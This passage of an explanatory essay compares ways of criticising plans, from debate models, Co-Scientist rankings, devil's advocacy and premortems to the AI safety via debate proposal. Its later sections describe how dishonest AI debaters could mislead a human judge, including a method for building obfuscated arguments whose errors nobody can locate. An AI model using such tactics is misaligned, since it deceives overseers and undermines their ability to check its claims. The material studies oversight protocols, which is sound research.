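The five aspects can favour the two debaters in 32 combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules under which the listener would judge the fewest of them wrongly. Suppose only one debater speaks. If any two favourable aspects are enough to win, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each combination in which the speaker has exactly two. A better rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with three or more favourable aspects always has two in one group, so nobody who deserves to win will lose. A speaker with exactly two wins only if both are in the same group, which is true in four combinations. This rule therefore reduces the listener's mistakes from ten to four while still requiring only two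 arguments.

If both debaters speak at the same time, with one argument each, the best rule leads to five mistakes. If one opens and the other replies, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves this is:

| Opening argument | Replies that win |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Whenever each side has a point to make, the tally is one each, so the listener can't use it to pick a winner. Yet this rule gives the right answer in 29 of the 32 cases, because the listener can also infer from a reply what the debater was unable to say. If the opener cites aspect 1 and the opponent replies with aspect 3, the opponent has made a true point of equal weight but still loses, since aspect 2 would have won and the opponent evidently didn't have it. Aspect 1 is also not a good enough reply to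 aspect 3, so between these two, whoever speaks first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule in their model contains a pair like this.

Glazer and Rubinstein also put questions to students in Tel Aviv. In one, an opponent quotes an expert's report that channel A had the better television programmes on Tuesday. The student has reports favouring channel B for both Wednesday and Thursday, but time to present only one. About 69 percent of 58 students chose Wednesday. The two reports are equally informative, but someone who skips Wednesday seems to be admitting that channel A was better that day too. Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

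Something similar could happen at the hospital if the critic says that the pharmacy's records failed to load in a test, and the project manager replies that staff training went well. Both statements may be true, and a tally would produce a draw. An attentive judge would notice that the project manager did not say anyone had repeated the pharmacy test.

Glazer and Rubinstein did not offer their model as a general theory of debate. It leaves out differences in the weight of flaws and the possibility that debaters bluff. The advantage of letting the opponent reply also depends on a rule that would be hard to explain in ordinary language. They tried a simpler version in which the aspects are five cities and the rules can refer only to whether a city is in the Far East. The best debate with a reply produced seven mistakes, while a single speaker who had to name two cities from the same group produced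 four.

Relaxing these restrictions can help debate. If the opener may assert without proof that three aspects are favourable, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them is not, the listener never makes a mistake and has to check only the aspect the opponent picks.

### A tournament of research proposals

Google's Co-Scientist uses debates to produce a ranking. It is an AI system that proposes research hypotheses and experiments, and since May 2026 it has been available to individual researchers, as Google DeepMind (2026) announced. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a tournament in which every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Elo ratings come from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it beats another and loses them when it is beaten, and an unexpected result moves the ratings further. McAleese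 and colleagues used the same scale to compare critics. On it, the estimated probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 400 points to about 91 percent.

An AI agent compares the highest-ranked hypotheses by simulating debates of several turns, which focus on novelty, correctness and testability. It gives lower-ranked hypotheses a single, shorter comparison to save computing power. The same agent decides which hypothesis is better, so there is no independent judge.

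Gottweis and colleagues also tested whether debate helped, using matches in which one of the two ideas was known to be correct. In 2,000 general matches, telling the system to stage a debate worked no better than telling it simply to compare the ideas when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but worked better with the newer 2.5 version. In 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, the debate instruction worked better with both. It also nearly removed a tendency to favour whichever idea came second.

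This is close to the fair comparison described above, because both instructions ended in the same kind of verdict. Part of the gain may still have come from the extra reasoning a debate involves. Like most experiments with AI debaters, the test also relied on ground truth.

It is harder to say whether the ratings pick out good proposals. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Co-Scientist's highest-rated answer was correct 78.4 percent of the time. For 11 open research problems, Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given it 2.5. In a search for leukaemia treatments, cancer specialists used the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions to help pick five existing drugs for testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That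 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that lower-ranked drugs would have done worse.

An Elo rating is also purely relative, so if both of the hospital's launch plans had the same fatal flaw, one would still win the match. Co-Scientist looks for such flaws in a separate review, where an agent breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, checks each one, and considers whether a false assumption is fundamental or can be repaired later. The step most like estimating whether a flaw is real and how much it matters therefore happens outside the debates.

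A tournament can also use plain comparisons. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a language model compares biological hypotheses in pairs on four criteria and returns a win, a loss or a tie. The system selects the four hypotheses with the highest Elo ratings in each round and then checks their predictions against patient data.

The ranking depends on who is judging, with or without a debate. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares research ideas from two AI systems, InsightAgents and AI Scientist-v2, counting a tie as half a win. On one measure of quality, InsightAgents received 77.0 percent of the points from the judge GPT-5.6 Sol but 34.0 percent from Claude Opus 4.8. InsightAgents scored higher with both judges when all five measures were averaged, so the averages alone don't show this disagreement.

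## Experiments with devil's advocates in planning groups

Since the 1970s, management researchers have compared the results of planners who had a critic with those of planners who had none, a comparison that AI-Plans' contests lacked. Many of the tasks were business cases or simulated companies, which are closer to a hospital's launch plan than questions with a known answer are. The researchers tested two forms of criticism and disagreed for years about which was better.

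### A critique or a rival plan

In *devil's advocacy*, one party presents a plan and another attacks it without offering an alternative. The hospital's devil's advocate would go through the launch plan looking for doubtful assumptions and ways it could fail. The project manager would then defend the plan or change it.

*Dialectical inquiry* adds a rival plan. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Mason argued that a planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and that existing techniques often failed to. Mason tried an alternative at RMK Abrasives, a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views on how to run it. They had to decide before anyone could test whose assumptions were right.

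Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes a structured debate between one side's plan and a counterplan, each with its own assumptions. The debate starts from a fixed pool of data about the company. At RMK Abrasives, Mason presented both sides and introduced no new evidence. Mason showed that figures such as profit and return on investment could each support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures, but they disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret them. Mason then asked them to write a new plan.

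If nobody already supports a rival plan, someone has to construct one by reversing the first plan's assumptions. The hospital's plan assumes that switching every ward at once is safer than running two systems side by side. A rival plan could assume the opposite and move one ward at a time. Debating the two plans might show that people were less worried about the speed of a return than about whether pharmacists could cope with two sets of records.

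James Emshoff and Ian Mitroff later added a step in which participants rated how important and how certain each assumption was. Decades later, some AI-Plans entrants rated their criticisms in a similar way.

### Cosier's doubts about the rival plan

Managers generally liked dialectical inquiry, but Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) pointed out in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* that the field studies hadn't shown that it led to better plans or performance. In their experiment, as Simko describes it, 108 business undergraduates managed a simulated shop that sold two products, setting the prices, product mix, advertising and sales promotion over eight rounds. After the second round, some received a plan and a counterplan, some a plan and a critique, some a single plan from an expert, and the rest nothing.

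Students with the critique made more profit than those with the counterplan or the expert's plan in all three simulated markets, and more than those without any help in two. Richard Cosier concluded that the conflict in dialectical inquiry seemed valuable, but that a rival plan might not be the best way to present it.

Cosier and Charles Schwenk later suggested that this was because two contradictory plans encourage a planner to choose one and accept its assumptions, while a critique encourages the planner to examine the existing plan's assumptions and perhaps develop new ones from the data. In 1982 Schwenk tested a combination of the two methods. Students who received a critique, with or without a counterplan, did better than those who received only a counterplan. The result fits Cosier's argument, but the students were predicting a company's price/earnings ratio from three other financial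 ratios, which isn't much like planning.

Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, used more realistic participants, asking 32 planners from the United Way of America, a charity, to write a planning report on the same case. The reports from the dialectical inquiry condition were generally worse than the others. However, Simko points out that these planners received their materials by post and worked alone. The students with the simulated shop hadn't debated either, and in both experiments "dialectical inquiry" meant reading two documents.

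Mason and Mitroff argued that the experiments had not reproduced dialectical inquiry properly. Mitroff saw the method as a way for people with a real interest in a decision to discover new options through heated argument, which students choosing between two sheets of paper could not do. Cosier (1981), in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, replied that planning needed controlled experiments and that supporters of the method were failing to accept unfavourable evidence. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order of presentation could also have affected the results of the prediction tasks.

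Even a useful critique can narrow people's thinking. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people advising a company proposed more overall strategies after reading a critique than after reading a counterplan or an expert's report alone. The critique, unlike the counterplan, also reduced the expert report's influence on their final recommendations. But people who read the critique came up with fewer ideas for the company's individual functions than people who received no help.

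### Letting groups argue

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) came closer to what Mason had in mind. They had groups of MBA students discuss a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Management educators and researchers then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. According to Simko, both forms of structured conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

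The rating of the recommendations measures the quality of the plan, while the rating of the assumptions is closer to a measure of the critique. A group could identify the doubtful assumption about the hospital's backups and still write a poor fallback plan. Both ratings also depend on the raters, and AI-Plans' judges showed how far experts can differ.

Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to continue working together and more accepting of the group's decision. This matters when the same people have to carry out the plan. If the nurses leave the meeting feeling that they lost, they may be less willing to carry out the hospital's plan, even if it is a better one.

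Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' work with their members' individual work. Groups using either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Simko reports that the conflict groups also outperformed their best member. So the improvement seems to have come from more than the most capable member persuading the others.

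Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning, because students might argue differently from people who plan for a living. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, but group members accepted those decisions less. With experience, the groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably. A hospital that tries a devil's advocate only once may therefore get worse results than it would with practice.

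To avoid relying on expert ratings, Simko had undergraduates, MBA students and managers run companies in a computerised business game and compared measures such as return on investment. Dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus, and so did dialectical exchange, a variant Simko had designed. The variant did about as well as the original, but its groups perceived significantly less conflict, so at least some of the unpleasantness of structured debate may be avoidable.

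Two more experiments compared the conflict procedures in groups. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had groups work on a case either face to face or through computers. The groups using computers considered more solutions and were happier with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

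The experiments do not agree on whether the rival plan adds anything:

| Experiment | Participants | Devil's advocacy compared with dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Cosier, Ruble and Aplin | undergraduates, no debate | higher profits |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | MBA groups | worse assumptions |
| Schweiger and colleagues | groups of middle managers | no difference |
| Stone and colleagues | 25 groups | better assumptions, but slower |
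| Valacich and Schwenk | face-to-face and computer groups | more alternatives, better recommendation |

Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the matter in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, which statistically combined the results of many studies. His conclusions differed from those of an earlier review of the same studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who carried out their own meta-analysis of conflict in teams, a second synthesis by Schwenk in 1990 found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not.

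In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The field studies deserve less weight on this question because they usually had no comparison group. But the experiments often left out the debate, and Fjermestad found that results varied with whether participants took an active part.

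The evidence therefore best supports having a critic over having none. Some of the benefit may come just from following a detailed procedure, since Fjermestad notes that groups that seek agreement without one often do worse than groups that follow one. There is much less reason to think a rival plan is worth the extra work when the hospital has only a few days. A rival plan makes more sense when people already favour one, as at RMK Abrasives.

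### Pretended and real dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether a devil's advocate, who argues an assigned side, is as useful as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant believed that the other group members were writing their own arguments, but the researchers had programmed those arguments in advance.

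On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some groups, a third person, B, argued for a high one. The researchers told the participant either that this was B's true opinion or that B had been asked to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference had to come from what the participant believed about B. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were original.

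In an earlier study, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view the group didn't know. The authentic dissenter was more effective than all three. So assigning the role seems to weaken the argument even when the advocate believes it.

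In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. At the hospital, the project manager could answer a devil's advocate's point about the backups and then dismiss it as part of the exercise, but would find it harder to dismiss a technician who says, "I wouldn't launch this."

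This doesn't contradict the management experiments, because Schweiger and his colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had no appointed critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with a sincere critic. If the technician doubts the fallback, the hospital should ask the technician to make the case against it instead of appointing a colleague who has no doubts. If everyone believes in the plan, an appointed critic may be the only one available. Like devil's advocates, partners who swap sides, as at AI-Plans, must argue at least part of the time for something they don't believe.

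But authentic dissent can also do harm. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles about disagreement among top managers over their firm's strategy. They concluded that such dissent is bad for organisations on average, because it damages the managers' relationships and disrupts how they share and combine information.

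The dissent in these firms is very different from a devil's advocate's. Executives who disagree about strategy may have budgets and reputations at stake and have to keep working together, while a participant in an experiment only attacks a plan for an hour. It is also harder to tell what causes what in firms, because nobody randomly assigns executives to disagree, and a failing company may give them more to disagree about. Samba and colleagues studied situations like the one Mason had found at RMK Abrasives, whereas the experiments tested procedures for handling or creating disagreement.

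The intensity of a dispute could also explain some of the difference. De Dreu and Weingart point to research in which teams made better decisions if their members had disagreed before the discussion. They add that this benefit quickly disappears as conflict becomes more intense.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In the psychologist Gary Klein's *premortem*, everyone on the team acts as a critic at the same time. *The Pre-Mortem*, a version of Klein's instructions adapted for the US National Weather Service, allows about an hour for the exercise. Once the team knows the plan, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces, without giving a reason, that the plan has failed so badly that team members are no longer speaking to each other.

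Each person then writes down possible reasons for the failure. Collins explains in *The premortem* that team members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The project manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. Nobody has to spoil the mood alone or defend the plan against the others. The procedure also has no judge to decide between incompatible reasons.

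Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 university students, who evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after the premortem as after either list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem condition.

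These results measure people's confidence in a plan, not whether the plan or the criticisms were sound. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so a fall in confidence is often an improvement. But if the flu plan was sound, the students who lost the most confidence in it were the most mistaken. Similarly, if a hospital team's confidence drops from 90 to 60 percent, that is an improvement only if 60 percent is more accurate.

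Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found the same effect with 53 students and a plan for responding to a possible security breach at a university. Imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups rather than alone made no significant difference to confidence. People may therefore be able to get this effect without meeting, though the sample was small.

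Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) compared the risks that teams identified through brainstorming and through premortems. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team used one of the two methods and had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes. Senior faculty members who did not know which method had produced each risk then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both scales counted as "quality risks". The premortem teams found significantly more of these and suggested more effective changes.

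The torpedo scenario also came from a real project, so the researchers could check whether teams had predicted the serious problems that its original planners missed. Premortem teams did better at this too. A past project provides something close to ground truth for a flaw in a plan, but it can't show whether the other risks a team listed would have mattered.

People who find a reason for failure may not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to take action to improve their results. The studies covered personal goals and predictions rather than group plans, but a project manager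 could easily blame an imagined failure on a supplier and leave the launch plan unchanged.

### Software that disagrees

An AI model can play devil's advocate without the career risk a person might face. The closest test of its effect on decisions uses a *hidden profile*, a task in which each group member has some information that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining it. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an earlier experiment of this type without AI, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction than groups in free discussion. That friction could make a decision harder to carry out.

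Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose, by text chat, the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member initially had information that favoured a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the conversation. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It was not told which candidate was best. It wrote to everyone together in half of these groups and to each member privately in the other half.

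Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With either version of the facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5 percent). That is a large improvement, but nearly all participants received a summary and most also received a devil's advocate message, so it's impossible to separate their effects. The facilitated groups also exchanged nearly 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were more likely to vote unanimously. A devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement, but the AI may have helped partly by bringing people together, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate.

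The task also had a correct answer that someone could prove by counting the candidates' "exceptional" ratings. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether the AI would help when no single fact can settle the matter. At the hospital that Friday, an AI might persuade a quiet technician to mention an untested backup, but the group would still have to decide how much that backup matters.

Speaking up is harder when the others in a group have more power. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose opinion was in the minority. In one condition, an AI regularly raised counterarguments, mostly as questions, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately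 to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors contributed more this way, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

Lee and colleagues measured how members experienced the discussion, not whether they made better decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested a similar AI devil's advocate, includes interviews with juniors about both the experience and the decisions. One felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another said that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy.

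## The proposal to oversee AI through debate

In the planning experiments, people could read the whole plan and follow the critic's objections, but AI systems may produce plans, programs and research that nobody can check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training such systems by having them argue in front of a human judge. Researchers have since worked out which questions a judge could in theory settle this way, and have found an objection they are still trying to answer.

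### The 2018 proposal

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems learn by playing many games against each other, much as programs have learned Go. After training, a user can take the answer without holding a debate. To save human time, developers would also train a model to predict people's verdicts and use it to judge most of the games.

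The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because the switch suggests that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they had fully trained systems in mind, which would already be using the best arguments they could find.

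The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a false statement fit everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit. If the assumption is right, both systems do best by telling the truth convincingly, and training should push them towards doing so. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a particular kind of question. In their informal game, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog but the judge could not. A liar who explained away the cat's green eye as a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. They found lying extremely difficult, but they ran no formal test with people.

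"AI Safety via Debate" reports a debate experiment run with software. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the judge's accuracy was 74.4 percent. This is a reason to make a critic write down the alleged flaw before the debate starts. But the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, whereas a project manager can be wrong about how long a data restore took.

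The two sides in this experiment had assigned answers, but in the full proposal each system chooses its own, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding a system for fooling the judge.

### One bad step

Suppose an AI system writes the hospital's launch plan, which has 100 steps that must all work. The board might need weeks to understand the whole plan. A critic who knows that step 62 copies the allergy records in the wrong format only has to point to that step. If the proposer defends it, the dispute narrows to one field in one file, which a judge can open and read without understanding the other 99 steps.

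Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. This keeps debates short because each debate follows only one of the possible lines of argument. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

Whether a proven flaw should decide a debate about a plan depends largely on how the claim is worded. A shortage of printers is a real flaw, but proving it shouldn't win a debate over whether to launch. However, if the proposer claims that staff can return to the old system by Monday morning, and every step of the return is necessary, one step that would fail is enough to refute the claim.

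Some arguments also combine many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a critic can attack a weak piece only if the proposer has overstated their confidence in it. They want experiments before relying on this approach, since people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### What a judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a *polynomial-time* procedure to study how much debate could help a judge decide harder problems. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists roughly define a manageable amount of work this way.

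Working alone, this judge can settle only the problems it can solve itself. If an adviser hands it a solution, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as fitting hundreds of shifts into a timetable. If a critic may reply, it can settle whether there is a proposal that survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

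Here q is the question, H is the judge, and each x is a statement by one of the debaters. The formula means that the proposer can open with a statement such that, whatever the critic replies, the proposer has an answer, and so on, until the judge rules for the proposer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on every problem in *PSPACE*, the set of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

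Counting prime numbers is an example. Suppose the proposer gives a figure for the number of primes below a million, and the critic says it is wrong. The proposer must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, either at least one of these counts is wrong or they don't add up to the total. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the proposer divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, only one number remains, so the judge can settle the dispute by checking the addition and testing whether that number is prime.

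The judge also has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate the judge must look at. In one of their procedures, the proposer writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the critic points to one that is wrong. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

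bits. The logarithm is the cost of reading where the critic is pointing, and the other three bits are the result of that step and its two inputs. For about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. More generally, they proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But one bit of a computation is far easier to check than a claim about nurses and paper charts, and somebody still has to write out the million steps.

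These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best argument, and that the judge never errs on the small question at the end. Real judges do err, although in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

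Most plans depend on forecasts, which cause another difficulty. Repeated halving can settle a dispute over a simulation in which each step follows from the last. If chance plays a part in each step, a dishonest debater can choose whichever outcomes help their case. A critic of the hospital's plan might describe ten setbacks, each with a one in three chance of happening. Each sounds believable, but if they are independent, all ten will happen in only about one in 59,000 launches. The project manager could reply with an equally believable story that ends well, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

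### Arguments with an error nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers or changed what they meant by a word partway through. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent this. One new rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. This made it risky to change the meaning of a word later. With human debaters, a teammate took the place of the copy.

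The researchers found no remedy for one tactic. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of containing the error.

Some arithmetic shows how little help that is to a judge. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be sound, the probability that all of them are sound is

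0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63 percent chance of at least one error, although no single step looks wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps and finds them all sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound rises only to 45 percent. To reach 90 percent, the judge would have to check about 90 steps. The honest side can face the same problem when its argument is long and correct. If its opponent insists that there must be an error somewhere, and the judge checks a few steps and finds nothing, the situation looks almost the same to the judge as when the argument really is flawed.

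The hospital's return to its old system could be such a chain. The 37 percent figure holds only if the steps are independent. If one technician tested all of them with the same faulty script, errors would tend to occur together, and the chance of no errors would be higher than 37 percent. But the board may not know that either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the tactic with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, which are extremely difficult to find. A judge could perhaps learn to distrust this particular argument, but the physics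 arguments had no similar sign that something was wrong.

They also describe how to produce obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a related claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50 percent chance of being true even though the answer is false. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this for many rounds. The resulting argument is likely to contain several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are and so can't reveal them.

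Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert, such as a ward sister who has been through two failed launches, may have good reason to be 90 percent confident without being able to write out the case in steps that a layperson can check.

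### Letting the critic be unsure

One reply is to make the debaters write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol, or set of rules for debate, that requires this and gives the side with the correct answer the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part works and answering every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

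Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. The proposer, whom they call the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims. The critic, or *estimator*, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. The last round compares the estimator's probability with the human's verdict.

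Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the main claim a zero percent chance. If the prover bets that 90 percent is too low for a subclaim, it gains 0.1 points if it has picked one of the nine true ones and loses 0.9 if it has picked the false one, so on average it gains nothing. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding an error that it can't find either.

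This makes life harder for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are correct, but a dishonest estimator says that one of them must be wrong. It can then give the conclusion no chance of being true while being off by only one percentage point on each step. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a *stable* argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

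ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of a plan have to work, ρ is 100, because a one percent risk in each step could add up to certain failure if the errors never coincided.

Fragility increases the number of debates needed for training. With d levels of subclaims, it takes roughly ρᵈ debates before the results provide a useful training signal. For three levels, this is 64 debates if ρ is 4, but a million if ρ is 100. The prover must also know the correct answers to the subclaims it raises. If it has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such rejections as a loss of usefulness, not of safety, because the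 protocol still gives a dishonest prover no advantage.

In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability. Beth Barnes had commented on the original version under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples from 2020, and she noted that the definition ruled out any proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such a proof in principle, but with the drawback described above.

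Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports its basic claims. But someone then has to know that the evidence is independent. If the hospital keeps two backups on the same server, one fire could destroy both.

Their proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and the method for constructing it needs correct answers that nobody has. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one using small language models with a billion parameters and questions about long passages of text, with a larger model judging the final subclaims. The provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates became uninformative. Guan and Hou blame the way such models learn and not just their size. But they tested only small models, and they trained the estimator to match the larger model's verdicts instead of giving both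 sides zero-sum rewards, so their result is weak evidence about larger systems trained more faithfully to the proposal.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

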